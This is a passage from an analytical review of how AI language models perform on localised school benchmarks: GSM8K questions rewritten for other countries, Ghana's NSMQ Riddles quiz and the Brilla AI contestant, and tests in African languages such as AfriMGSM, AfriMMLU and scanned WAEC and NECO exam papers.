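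Handing the job to a stronger model would not be safe either. In *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, Suchdev and Lovato (2026) had three models from 2025 translate and adapt 60 GSM8K problems for pupils in India, Pakistan and Italy. For pupils in Pakistan, models turned an Easter egg hunt into an egg-finding competition at Eid, which is not an Eid custom. In Bengali versions for pupils in India, the models used the Bangladeshi taka in 77 of 101 mentions of currency. Each model also tended to reuse the same few names. Suchdev and Lovato did not test whether models could solve the adapted problems, but a benchmark built this way would contain errors that look like authentic local details to anyone who does not know the place.

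### Memorised wording, longer questions and chance

If models have memorised some of GSM8K's questions, any change of wording could lower their scores, even a change from one American name to another. The results for different countries fit this explanation fairly well, because most of the drop is common to all six versions, including the one for Moldova, the only European country. Scores fell by an average of 1.8 points for Haiti, 1.9 for Moldova, 2.3 for Suriname and the Solomon Islands, and 2.5 for Pakistan and Somalia.

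For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates, generated 50 new versions of each, and tested 25 models. Of these, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on versions with both names and numbers changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the originals may have leaked into the training data.

When they changed only names, foods, places and similar details, the original scores were much closer to the middle of the range. Swapping familiar names for other familiar names seems to lower scores little on average, which is evidence that memorised wording doesn't fully explain the drop in the Pakistani and Somali versions. But each of the 100 original questions is worth one percentage point, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of two points.

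Later work has also weakened the evidence that the models had memorised the originals. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models using statistics that account for differences in question difficulty. Only eight showed a significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. Karim and colleagues and Tomar and colleagues kept the numbers the same, so larger numbers can't explain the drops they found.

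For two models, including Gemma 2 9B, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned from the training data. But a closely related version of Gemma 2 9B lost only 1.7 points in Karim and colleagues' test, less than average, although memorisation should have made it especially sensitive to new wording.

Longer questions are another possible cause. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and an unusual name may take more of them than a common one. In the question about household chores, the Moldovan names raised the count from 104 tokens to 109. An experiment in *Can LLMs Solve longer Math Word Problems Better?* (2024) suggests that GPT-3.5 had more trouble with GSM8K's longer questions, but those questions had more text to follow, while extra tokens in a name add nothing to work out. Models also make errors with short names. In an example from Tomar and colleagues,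 Mixtral, another model from Mistral, correctly answered a question about the time Jim spends watching television and reading. When Jim became Li or Ken, the model ignored that he does this three times a week and answered 12 hours instead of 36.

That error may be chance, since nothing else in the question seems foreign. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores on the 50 sets of new questions differed by more than 12 points, though the required steps were the same. Scores still varied when only names changed, but by less. Chance can explain the 114 questions that Llama 3.1 8B got right only in the Somali version, and probably most of the 185 that it got right only in the original, but it does not explain why the second number is so much larger.

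To help separate these explanations, researchers could run a control version of Karim and colleagues' script with a dictionary of American names, foods and shops, so that Lisa and Peter became Megan and Josh and sold granola bars. If models lost two points on this version too, the cause would be memorisation or clumsy substitution. If they lost nothing, the local content would be responsible, and a version written by teachers in Pakistan or Kenya could show how much of the loss remained once the questions made sense. Neither study included such a control, so it is unknown how much of the drop comes from cultural unfamiliarity, though it is probably less than two points for most of the models.

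### Whether the gap shrinks as models improve

The newest models tested in both studies date from early 2025, although Karim and colleagues revised their paper in April 2026.

Among the models tested, those with higher original scores did not always lose less on the rewritten questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest original score and the smallest average drop, and Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest score and the largest drop. But Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the second-highest score, had a larger drop than Gemma 2 9B, which had one of the lowest scores. Results within model families were also mixed. The average drop was smaller for Llama 3.1 70B than for the 8B version, and smaller for Phi-4 than for Phi-3 Medium. It was larger for Gemma 2 27B than for the 9B version, and slightly larger for Gemini 2.0 Flash than for Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B.

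The gap must still shrink as scores approach 100%, because a model that answers 99% of the rewritten questions correctly can have lost at most one point. School arithmetic is easy for the strongest models of late 2026, so their gap on a well-written local version is probably close to zero. Small models may still have a larger gap. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Llama in either study, lost 4.5 points on average in one and about 5 on the African version in the other.

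Better models would still make the errors that come from the questions themselves. If a model counts one ticket for Mary's father-in-law because of how it reads the sentence, better arithmetic will not change its answer. Teachers from the six countries should solve these versions before anyone uses them to test newer models, and any question on which they disagree with the answer key should be removed.

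## NSMQ Riddles: a test built from Ghana's National Science and Maths Quiz

Replacing the names and foods in GSM8K does not change the American curriculum behind its questions. NSMQ Riddles instead takes its questions from the National Science and Maths Quiz (NSMQ), a televised contest for Ghana's senior high schools. Academics at the University of Ghana wrote the questions.

Boateng and colleagues, who built the benchmark, argue that developers mostly evaluate models on Western material, so the results show little about how well the models would serve African schools. Developers who want to build tools for African pupils have nothing to measure their progress against. They say that adding datasets from the Global South would help developers make models that work in more school systems, which could reduce inequality in education.

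The standard tests do lack African material, but it is less clear that a Ghanaian test will reveal weaknesses that American tests have missed. It would do so only if models did worse on Ghanaian questions than on equally hard American ones.

### How the quiz works

The quiz began in 1993. Schools qualify through regional competitions and then go through five national stages, from the preliminaries to the grand finale. Three schools meet in each contest, and each sends a team of two students. Boateng, Kumbol and Kaufmann (2023), in *Can an AI Win Ghana's National Science and Maths Quiz?*, describe the five rounds. (Elsie Effah Kaufmann, a professor of biomedical engineering, is also the quiz mistress.)

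| Round | Task | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fundamental concepts | Short questions to one team at a time | 3, with some partial credit; rivals can win 1 or lose 1 on a missed question |
| 2. Speed race | Short questions to all three teams, who ring a bell to answer | 3, 2 or 1, depending on the attempt; −1 for a wrong answer |
| 3. Problem of the day | One longer problem, solved in writing in four minutes | Up to 10 |
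| 4. True or false | Statements to one team at a time | 2; −1 for a wrong answer |
| 5. Riddles | Clues to all three teams, who ring a bell to answer | 5 on the first clue, 4 on the second, 3 on any later clue |

Many of the questions would suit any secondary school. One first-round question asks how many committees of three students and two teachers can be formed from seven students and five teachers. There are 35 ways to choose the students and 10 ways to choose the teachers, so the answer is 350. In the speed race, teams had to correct the chemical name "2-ethylpentane". The longest carbon chain in that molecule has six atoms, not five, so its proper name is 3-methylhexane.

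The last round has four riddles, one each for biology, chemistry, physics and maths, and it often decides the contest. The clues start vague and become more specific. In one maths riddle, the first clue is that the answer is a quadrilateral. The second is that its diagonals bisect the angles at its corners, which makes it a rhombus, a shape with four equal sides. The next two clues, that the diagonals are perpendicular and that they bisect each other, add nothing because both are true of every rhombus. The fifth is that the diagonals are the same length, and the only rhombus with equal diagonals is a square.

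A team that rings on the second clue and answers "rhombus" is wrong, even though a rhombus fits the clues so far. A team that guesses "square" at that point gets four points. If it waits until it is certain, it gets three, as long as no other team rings first. The round therefore tests judgement about when to answer as well as knowledge.

### Brilla AI and the 2023 final

The benchmark grew out of the NSMQ AI Grand Challenge, which Boateng, Kumbol and Kaufmann proposed in January 2023. The goal was to build an AI that competes live in the quiz and beats the best contestants in every round and stage. The researchers modelled the challenge on earlier contests between people and machines, such as IBM's victory on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. A live quiz appealed to them because a system for Ghanaian pupils would have to understand spoken questions. Boateng and Kumbol also have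 a commercial interest in the subject, as they work at Kwame AI, a start-up that makes a question-answering service for West African science pupils.

Boateng, Mensah and colleagues (2024) describe the first contestant they built in *Brilla AI*. It had four parts that ran in sequence. Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, transcribed the quiz mistress's speech in five-second segments. A small language model then separated the clues from other studio talk. Mistral 7B, a small open model, generated possible answers, and a speech program read out the chosen answer in a Ghanaian accent.

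The system decided when to answer by having Mistral generate three answers after each new piece of the riddle and counting how often each answer had come up so far. Once an answer's count reached a set threshold, the system gave that answer. A low threshold made the system answer earlier but made it more likely to be wrong.

In October 2023 Brilla AI took part remotely and unofficially in the riddles round of the grand finale. The competing schools were PRESEC-Legon, Achimota School and Opoku Ware School, according to Adomonline's *NSMQ 2023*. In the first riddle, Whisper transcribed "first riddle" as "test riddle", so the system did not detect that the riddle had begun. It answered the second and third riddles too early and got both wrong. In the fourth, it missed the first clue but picked up the next two and answered correctly before a student did.

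Brilla AI solved one of the four riddles, which tied it with the second-placed school in that round, but this took some luck. When Boateng, Mensah and colleagues simulated live conditions with the 156 riddles from the 2019 quiz, Mistral solved 12.8% of them. At that rate, a system would solve at least one of four riddles about 42% of the time.

The misheard word was part of a wider problem. Before the final, the team had tested every version of Whisper on three clips of the quiz, each about 15 seconds long, and found high error rates. Three clips are far too few for a reliable figure, but a larger study, *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), supports the finding. It found that a more recent version of Whisper had a word error rate of 27.2% on Ghanaian English, compared with 16.7% on Kenyan English. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.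 Microsoft's speech service did a little better on the Ghanaian recordings, at 23.0%.

Producing clear speech was also difficult. The team trained the speech program on recordings of three Ghanaians. The quiz mistress's voice was the clearest, but it would have confused viewers, so the team used another. Automatic transcripts of that voice had a word error rate of 63% for scientific and mathematical phrases, compared with 18% for everyday conversation, so a pupil might have trouble understanding a correct answer.

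### The dataset and its two tests

NSMQ Riddles gives models the riddles as text rather than speech. Boateng and colleagues collected 1,840 riddles, split roughly equally among the four subjects, from 11 years of the quiz between 2009 and 2021 (there was no contest in 2010 or 2011). Each riddle has at least three clues, with an average of five, and the answer is usually a number, a word or a short phrase. The researchers describe the questions as aligned with the curriculum of the WASSCE, the West African school-leaving exam.

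To compare models with students, the researchers also needed to know who had answered each riddle and on which clue. They recorded this by watching videos of the contests, but had the resources to finish only 2019 and 2020. They then tested the models only on the 2019 riddles, so all the published results are based on 156 riddles, about 8% of the dataset.

The six models were three closed ones (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and three with public weights (Kimi-K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120B). Each ran at a low and a high reasoning setting. The prompt cast the model as a science prodigy in a national competition and included one solved riddle as an example.

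In the first test, the models received all the clues at once and gave one answer. The second, which Boateng and colleagues call a real-time proxy, imitated the live quiz. The models received the riddle seven words at a time, because the quiz mistress reads about seven words in five seconds. After each piece, a model gave an answer and marked it "sure" or "not sure". The first "sure" answer was final, and if there was none, the last answer counted.

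The first two pieces of the riddle about the square describe diagonals that bisect the angles and are perpendicular. If a model then answered "rhombus" with high confidence, it would never receive the clue about the diagonals' length.

The table gives the results at the high reasoning setting. Exact match is the main score in both tests. The points follow the quiz's 5-4-3 scheme.

| | All clues, exact match | All clues, fuzzy match | Staged, exact match | Staged, points | Average clue of correct answers |
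|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.54% | 91.03% | 75.64% | 366 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.97% | 89.74% | 73.72% | 358 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.62% | 89.74% | 51.28% | 273 | 3.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 80.77% | 88.46% | 66.03% | 315 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.28% | 83.33% | 51.28% | 252 | 4.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.33% | 87.82% | 46.79% | 241 | 3.2 |
| Students | – | – | 78.21% | 377 | 4.4 |

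Two years earlier, Boateng, Mensah and colleagues had tested GPT-3.5 on the same 156 riddles with all the clues, and it scored 40.4%. The prompts may have differed, but that can hardly account for a 46-point improvement.

### Whether the students really won

Boateng and colleagues conclude that the best models perform worse than the smartest students in the quiz and would probably lose the riddles round to them. Their evidence is the staged test, in which the students solved 122 of the 156 riddles and GPT-5.4 solved 118.

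A gap of four riddles is well within the range of chance. If the two scores came from separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.7564 × 0.2436 / 156 + 0.7821 × 0.2179 / 156) = 0.048,

or 4.8 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is then about 9.3 points on either side of a gap of 2.6. The result is compatible with anything from a 12-point lead for the students to a 7-point lead for GPT-5.4.

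The students and the model faced the same riddles, so McNemar's test, which counts only the riddles that one side solved and the other missed, would be more suitable. Boateng and colleagues do not give the riddle-by-riddle results that the test requires, but the evidence for the students would be strongest if they had solved all 118 riddles that GPT-5.4 solved and four more. A split of four to nothing would occur by chance one time in eight. Any other way of reaching 122 and 118 gives weaker evidence, so the gap cannot be significant at the usual 5% level.

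The student score is slightly uncertain. Boateng, Mensah and colleagues had put it at 76.3% for the same 156 riddles, which is 119 riddles instead of 122. With that score, the students would have led GPT-5.4 by one riddle instead of four. Faults in the video recordings also left incomplete records for four of the 2019 riddles, the same number as the larger lead.

Under fuzzy match instead of exact match, GPT-5.4 solved 127 riddles in the staged test, five more than the students. Boateng and colleagues prefer exact match because the quiz accepts only the exact term. But the students had a human judge, who can recognise a correct answer that isn't on a list of accepted answers. The fairest comparison would have the same judge mark the model's answers.

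#### One model against three schools

The 78.21% for "students" in the table combines the correct answers of rival schools. Boateng and colleagues recorded which school answered each riddle, and a riddle counts as solved if any of the three schools in the contest got it right. The figure covers 39 contests, most of which were not finals.

The 2023 grand finale illustrates the difference. One school solved two riddles (leaving aside the one that Brilla AI also solved), another solved one, and the third solved none. Pooling the results this way would credit "the students" with at least three of the four riddles, although the second and third schools each solved far fewer.

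Pooling makes the students look stronger than any one school, since three teams get a chance at each riddle. A single school's ability can't be recovered from these records, because a riddle ends as soon as one team answers correctly, whether or not the others knew the answer. The conditions also favoured the models, which read clean text while the students had to listen, think and ring a bell before their rivals did.

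The prediction that the model would lose a live round is doubtful for the same reason. GPT-5.4's correct answers came on average at clue 4.38 and the students' at clue 4.43, so the two were about equally fast. If the model beat all three schools to two of the four riddles, the schools would have only two left to share, and none could solve more than the model did. The model could still lose the round through mishearing or delays, since a single misheard phrase left Brilla AI with no chance at one of the four riddles in 2023.

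#### Knowing when to answer

GPT-5.4 solved 135 riddles when it saw all the clues, 13 more than the students. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 132 with all the clues but only 80 in the staged test, where it often answered too early.

Whether that was a mistake depends on how points were awarded. The printed prompt doesn't include the points scheme or mention rival teams, so a model had to decide what "sure" meant without knowing how an early answer or a wrong one would be scored.

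The scheme makes a great difference to the best strategy. Call the chance of being right after clue *k* *p*ₖ. Then an answer is worth, on average,

- 5 × *p*₁ on the first clue
- 4 × *p*₂ on the second
- 3 × *p*ₖ on any later clue.

A correct answer earns three points at any time from the third clue on, so a model playing alone that has reached that clue should read the riddle to the end. If it has an 86.5% chance of being right with all the clues, it can expect about 2.6 points by waiting. It should therefore answer on the first clue only if its chance of being right is at least 52%, and on the second only if it is at least 65%.

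No rival could answer first in the staged test, so a model that waited for the last clue would have done very well. Every riddle has at least three clues, and a correct answer on the last one always earns three points. GPT-5.4 gave 135 correct answers in the first test, so it would have scored 405 points by waiting, compared with the students' 377. Claude Opus 4.6 would have scored 396, Gemini 3.1 Pro 393, GPT-OSS-120B 390 and Kimi-K2.5 378. Only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 357, would still have trailed the students.

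Those totals would be lower in a real contest, where other teams would answer first. But they mean that the ranking of models against students depends on an instruction that Boateng and colleagues could have added in one sentence. They could rerun the test with the scheme in the prompt, and then simulate the competition by ending each riddle at the clue where the students answered it in 2019.

The students' lead on points has little to do with speed. If all 122 of their correct answers had come on the third clue or later, they would have scored 366 points, so early answers added 11. Early answers added 12 points for GPT-5.4. The students solved four more riddles than GPT-5.4, worth 12 points at three points each, which is enough to account for the whole 11-point gap.

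### Why chemistry was harder

Chemistry was the weakest subject for every model at both reasoning settings. With all the clues, GPT-5.4 had these results at the high setting:

| Subject | Riddles | Exact match | Fuzzy match | Still wrong under fuzzy match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 38 | 35 (92%) | 36 (95%) | 2 |
| Chemistry | 44 | 33 (75%) | 36 (82%) | 8 |
| Physics | 38 | 34 (89%) | 36 (95%) | 2 |
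| Maths | 36 | 33 (92%) | 34 (94%) | 2 |

GPT-5.4 had the best chemistry score of any model, at 75%, while DeepSeek-V3.1 scored as low as 55%. Of GPT-5.4's 21 wrong answers, 11 were in chemistry.

A chemical often has several correct names, so exact matching may have marked some correct answers wrong. If GPT-5.4 had missed chemistry riddles at the same rate as the others, it would have got about four wrong, seven fewer than it did. Fuzzy matching still leaves between five and six extra misses, so small differences in wording, such as a plural or an added word, account for only one or two of the seven.

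However, fuzzy matching is a poor test of this because it cannot recognise an unlisted name for the same substance. The answer to one riddle is "2-aminoethanoic acid", which most American textbooks call glycine. A model that answered "glycine" would be marked wrong unless that name was also on the list.

Most of the errors that Boateng and colleagues describe are of a different kind. For 2-aminoethanoic acid, a model answered "amino acid", which is only the compound's class. Others answered "alkane" for cyclohexane and "base" for milk of magnesia. No reasonable examiner would accept these answers, and a longer list of accepted names would not make them correct. Boateng and colleagues interpret them as showing a lack of nuanced understanding.

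That may be too harsh in some cases. One model answered "free radical substitution" where the key had "chlorination of methane". Chlorine reacts with methane by free radical substitution, so the model had evidently identified the chemistry but named the mechanism instead of the reaction. It may have misjudged how specific the answer had to be, a convention that regular viewers of the quiz would know. The only example in the prompt had a fairly general answer, "oscillator".

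Most of the chemistry loss therefore looks real, in that a human judge would reject the models' answers, but some of it may reflect unfamiliarity with the quiz more than ignorance of chemistry. A Ghanaian chemistry teacher could settle this for GPT-5.4 by marking 11 answers. The chemistry riddles of 2019 may also have been harder than those in other subjects. The students' results in each subject would help show whether they were, but Boateng and colleagues do not report them.

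### Leaked answers and newer models

Recordings of the 2019 contests are on YouTube, so some models may have seen the riddles and their answers in training. Boateng and colleagues acknowledge this but did not test for it. Contamination would have raised the models' scores, so the students' lead might have been larger without it.

Altering the riddles would be a simple check for memorisation. If the last clue in the square riddle were changed to say that the diagonals differ in length, the answer would become "rhombus", but a model that had memorised the original would probably still say "square". Changes like this can have large effects. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), GPT-5.4 correctly answered 91.1% of ordinary riddles but only 43.5% of puzzles that looked like riddles but had no trick. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98.8% on the first set and 30.1% on the second. Most of the models often looked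 for a trick that was not there.

New riddles would be better still, and the quiz produces them every year. Graphic Online's *PRESEC wins NSMQ for the 9th time* reports that Presbyterian Boys' Senior High School at Legon won the 2026 edition. That contest took place after Boateng and colleagues published their results in May, so none of the six models can have trained on its riddles.

Developers have since replaced the leading models in the study, and nobody seems to have published results for their successors on NSMQ Riddles. One obstacle is that researchers have to request the dataset by email. This keeps the written riddles from spreading further online, but it also makes developers less likely to include them in routine evaluations.

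Newer models would probably do better. In July 2026, models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each scored 100% on that month's International Mathematical Olympiad questions, according to Digital Journal's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Olympiad problems are far harder than a riddle about a square, but these scores are weak evidence of ability in chemistry and no evidence of how well a model judges when to ring the bell. With all the clues, GPT-5.4 failed to solve only 14 riddles under fuzzy match, so the easier of the two tests will soon be of little use for comparing the strongest models.

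### What is Ghanaian about Heisenberg's principle

One of the physics riddles describes a principle that is "definite", despite its name, and limits how precisely anyone can measure certain pairs of quantities at once. The answer is the Heisenberg uncertainty principle, which a physics student in Chicago would also learn. The other riddles that Boateng and colleagues print do not mention Ghana, and their answers include methane, moment of inertia, angle of depression and spiracle, the opening through which an insect breathes.

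Across the four kinds of representation, the benchmark is Ghanaian in its authors and mostly in its source curriculum. It is in English, and local places and objects seem to be rare, although Boateng, Kumbol and Kaufmann note that the wider quiz includes some Ghanaian terms, such as the country's currency, the cedi.

The riddles also follow the curriculum less closely than "WASSCE-aligned" suggests. According to the same 2023 paper, questions after the quarter-finals sometimes go beyond the Ghanaian school syllabus into university science and the history of science, so a model could miss one of these riddles and still know everything a WASSCE candidate needs. Answering a riddle means naming a concept, whereas an exam candidate has to explain it or use it in a calculation.

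The study can't show whether the Ghanaian origin makes the test harder for models, because it includes no American riddles for comparison. The physics results give little sign that it does, since Claude Opus 4.6 got 37 of 38 riddles right under fuzzy match. In chemistry, the reported errors are mainly answers that were too general, although West African naming could matter. The difficulty may come from the riddle format, which is unlike anything in the standard tests. To separate the effects of origin and format, the same writers could compose riddles from an American syllabus, with the same number of clues and similar answers. If models lost as many points on those, the format would be responsible.

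The test's Ghanaian origin is still useful, even if it turns out not to affect the scores. Unlike any American test, NSMQ Riddles provides direct evidence that leading models recognise most of the science that Ghanaian academics consider worth asking about. Results from Ghanaian students are also available, and people in Accra can rule on disputed answers.

Boateng and colleagues plan to add more years, recorded speech and the other rounds of the quiz. The third round may be the most useful addition for schools because it gives students four minutes to write out the solution to a multi-part problem, which is much closer to a WASSCE paper than a riddle is.

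## Tests in African languages

NSMQ Riddles is a Ghanaian test in English, while AfriMGSM translates American word problems into Yoruba, Twi and other African languages. Many African pupils sit their secondary science and maths exams in English, French or Portuguese, so a test in Yoruba and a test of the Nigerian syllabus measure different abilities. A model could answer every question on a WASSCE physics paper but be unable to explain the answers in Yoruba, or write good Yoruba without knowing which topics the exam covers.

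### American questions in sixteen languages

*IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024) has three tests in African languages. The team hired professional translators through a coordinator for each language, who also checked the translations. Two of the tests include maths. AfriMGSM has 250 word problems from GSM8K, and the model has to produce the right number. AfriMMLU has 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, 100 in each of five subjects: elementary maths, high-school geography, high-school microeconomics, international law and "global facts".

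Neither test has any physics, chemistry or biology. Adelani and colleagues chose subjects they thought were culturally neutral and translatable. Many African countries teach technical subjects only in English or French, which makes it extremely hard to translate such questions into languages like Luganda.

The table shows GPT-4o's scores (in %) in some of the languages. For the third column, a program called NLLB-200 first translated the questions back into English.

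| Language | AfriMGSM | AfriMGSM, translated into English first | AfriMMLU, all subjects | AfriMMLU, elementary maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84.0 | – | 87.4 | 88 |
| French | 68.8 | 70.0 | 83.2 | 83 |
| Swahili | 78.8 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 87 |
| Hausa | 64.8 | 46.8 | 67.2 | 73 |
| Yoruba | 62.0 | 47.2 | 61.2 | 80 |
| Amharic | 57.6 | 48.4 | 59.8 | 76 |
| Twi | 31.2 | 26.4 | 43.2 | 68 |
| Wolof | 28.0 | 16.0 | 37.8 | 61 |
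| Ewe | 8.8 | 23.6 | 33.6 | 55 |
| Average of 16 African languages | 52.6 | 42.6 | 60.0 | 75.1 |

The questions are the same in every row, so the lower scores must come from the language, the quality of the translation or the scoring.

Of the five subjects, maths had the smallest gap between English and the African languages. GPT-4o's average score in the African languages was 13 points below its English score in elementary maths, compared with 37 points in geography and 44 in microeconomics. But on AfriMGSM, which also tests elementary maths, the gap was 31 points.

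Adelani and colleagues suggest that multiple choice makes the AfriMMLU questions easier. Guessing can explain only a little of the difference. If a model answers a share *k* of four-option questions correctly without guessing and guesses the rest, its score is *k* + 0.25 × (1 − *k*). A score of 88% then corresponds to 84% answered without guessing, and 75.1% to about 67%, so removing the guesses widens the gap from 13 points to 17. Length may matter more, because AfriMGSM's questions are nearly three times as long on average, and a model that misreads one clause of a word problem will usually get the wrong number.

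Some of the 31-point gap may have nothing to do with African languages. GPT-4o lost 15 points in French, a language in which it is fluent. Bad translation cannot fully explain that loss, because Google's Gemma 2 27B, a much weaker model, lost fewer than six points on the same French questions. GPT-4o may have answered in a form that the scoring program could not always read. If that also happened in the African languages, the true gap is smaller than 31 points, perhaps by as much as half.

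The lowest scores are also the hardest to interpret. Adelani and colleagues checked translation quality automatically, and Twi, Wolof and Lingala came out worst, but the program they used had not been trained on those three languages. Translators also worked from French instead of English for Ewe, Lingala and Wolof, so those questions had been translated twice. A Wolof speaker would need to solve the 250 problems to show how many still make sense.

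Translating the questions back into English with NLLB-200 greatly improved the open models' scores. Gemma 2 27B rose from 28.5% to 46.1% on AfriMGSM, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B from 24.6% to 45.6%. These models could evidently do more of the arithmetic than their scores in the African languages indicated. Even the higher scores understate their ability, because NLLB-200 makes errors. Llama got 86.8% on the original English questions but only 73.6% on questions translated from French. GPT-4o did worse with translation in every African language in the table except Ewe, which suggests that it handled most of these languages better than NLLB-200 did.

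### Science questions and later models

Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues (2025) combined 22 new and existing datasets covering 64 African languages in *AfroBench*, and have since added results for newer models. Uhura, the dataset closest to a science exam, consists of questions from the easier part of ARC, a collection of mostly American school tests, that human translators put into six African languages. GPT-4o averaged 85.7% on Uhura and Gemma 2 27B averaged 56.3%. GPT-4 had already scored 96% on ARC's harder questions in English, so GPT-4o probably scored at least ten points lower on school science in these languages than it would have in English.

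The scores vary with the amount of text available in each language. Ojo and colleagues found that, of the African languages in a smaller version of the benchmark, Swahili had the best results and Wolof the worst. One large web collection contains more than 2.4 gigabytes of text in Swahili and about five megabytes in Wolof.

In one Yoruba problem from AfriMGSM, Ryan plants two flowers a day for 15 days, and five of them do not grow. The answer is 2 × 15 − 5 = 25. GPT-4o replied in Yoruba that he had 30 flowers. After seeing eight worked examples, it wrote out the subtraction and reached 25. Across all the languages, the examples raised its maths score by about five points, so some of its errors came from how it approached the task rather than from not knowing the words.

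*African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for later models on the smaller version, which has 14 African languages and leaves out Twi and Ewe. The table combines the report's AfriMGSM results with earlier ones from Ojo and colleagues.

| Model | English | Average of 14 African languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 85.6% | 30.6% | 55.0 |
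| Gemma 3 27B | 87.6% | 47.5% | 40.1 |
| GPT-4o | 88.8% | 57.3% | 31.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.4% | 59.9% | 22.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.8% | 57.7% | 29.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.8% | 67.5% | 25.3 |
| Llama 4 | 97.6% | 65.0% | 32.6 |

Newer models did better in the African languages, but not every change in the gap between English and African-language scores reflects progress. GPT-4.1's gap is nine points smaller than GPT-4o's, but about six of those points come from a lower score in English. Llama 4's results on other parts of the benchmark clearly don't measure its ability. It scored 11.2% on the English multiple-choice questions from MMLU, where guessing would give 25%.

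Public rankings for African languages lag well behind the models people use. The readiness report came out in October 2026, but the newest models it covers date from 2025. The project's website, McGill NLP's *How Good are Large Language Models on African Languages?*, still listed GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the leaders in October 2025.

Azime and colleagues assessed which African languages are ready to be included in AI safety tests. They sorted the languages into four groups, from "fully ready" to "foundational support needed", based on the amount of text online, benchmark scores, national AI policies and numbers of speakers. They put every language outside FLORES-200, a translation benchmark, in the lowest group, except Nigerian Pidgin. This left 58 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages to rank. Among the unranked languages, the maths benchmark AfriMGSM covers only Vai, a West African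 language, so there is little evidence of how well models do school maths in the others.

### Yoruba and Swahili in 2026

The most recent figures come from the developer Anthropic. Its customer documentation page *Multilingual support* gives each model's Global MMLU scores as a percentage of that model's English score.

| Model | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.2% | 98.5% |
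| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 94.0% | 87.0% |

If Fable 5.2 scored 90% in English, its Yoruba score would be 88.7%. In an earlier version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, the best figure for any model was 91.1% in Swahili and 80.3% in Yoruba, and the lowest Yoruba figure was 52.7%. The earlier tests used OpenAI's professional translation, which also supplied Global MMLU's Swahili and Yoruba questions, so the results are more comparable over time than the benchmarks' different names suggest.

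The strongest models have nearly closed the gap in Yoruba and Swahili, which was very large in 2024, but small models have not. Both are among the better-resourced African languages, and Anthropic gives no figures for Twi, Wolof or Ewe, where GPT-4o did worst. MMLU is also multiple choice, and the English originals may have been in a model's training data, so the 98.5% figure could overstate how well a model would do as a tutor that has to explain its working in Yoruba.

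### Nigerian exam papers as images

Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Multimodal LLMs with African Standardized Exams*, used original exam questions instead of translations. They bought or borrowed papers from 2008 to 2024 set by the West African Examinations Council (WAEC) and Nigeria's National Examinations Council (NECO), scanned them, and cut out each multiple-choice question as a separate image. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku each had to read the image and give a probability for each option. The option a model rated most probable counted as its answer.

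Each model received every question twice, once with instructions in English and once with instructions in the African language of the exam. The table gives the figure for English instructions first. Fluent speakers, mostly students with an interest in language technology, answered the same questions.

| Exam | Questions | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Haiku | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
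| English | 269 | 90% | 74% | 55% | – |
| Yoruba | 378 | 32%, 33% | 34%, 30% | 26%, 27% | 56% |
| Igbo | 114 | 27%, 29% | 32%, 36% | 18%, 24% | 52% |
| Hausa | 76 | 39%, 43% | 37%, 45% | 29%, 24% | 68% |

According to the abstract, accuracy fell below 40% for African languages, but two of the Hausa results are higher. Guessing would give an accuracy of 20% to 25%, so Claude 3.5 Haiku had hardly any success with the Igbo papers.

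These papers test Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa as school subjects, as an English exam does for American pupils. They are not science exams in those languages. *NaijaRC* (2023), a reading test built from the comprehension passages in the WASSCE papers for the same three subjects, notes that each is compulsory in the part of Nigeria where people speak the language. Even in Yoruba-speaking Ibadan, candidates take WASSCE chemistry in English.

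The scores of 90% and about 33% also come from different exams, not the same questions in two languages. The Yoruba exam may be harder, since fluent speakers got only 56% of it right. The models may have misread some images too, because Yoruba marks tone with accents that are easy to lose in a scan. Nobody checked this by giving the models the same questions as typed text.

One part of the experiment holds the questions constant. GPT-4o's score on the English exam fell from 90% to 80%, a loss of 29 questions, when the instructions were in Yoruba instead of English. Olufemi and colleagues also report that instructions in the exam's own language usually helped. Scores rose in seven of nine comparisons, but never by more than six questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 16 fewer questions correctly on the Yoruba papers when the instructions were in Yoruba.

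### Missing facts and missing language

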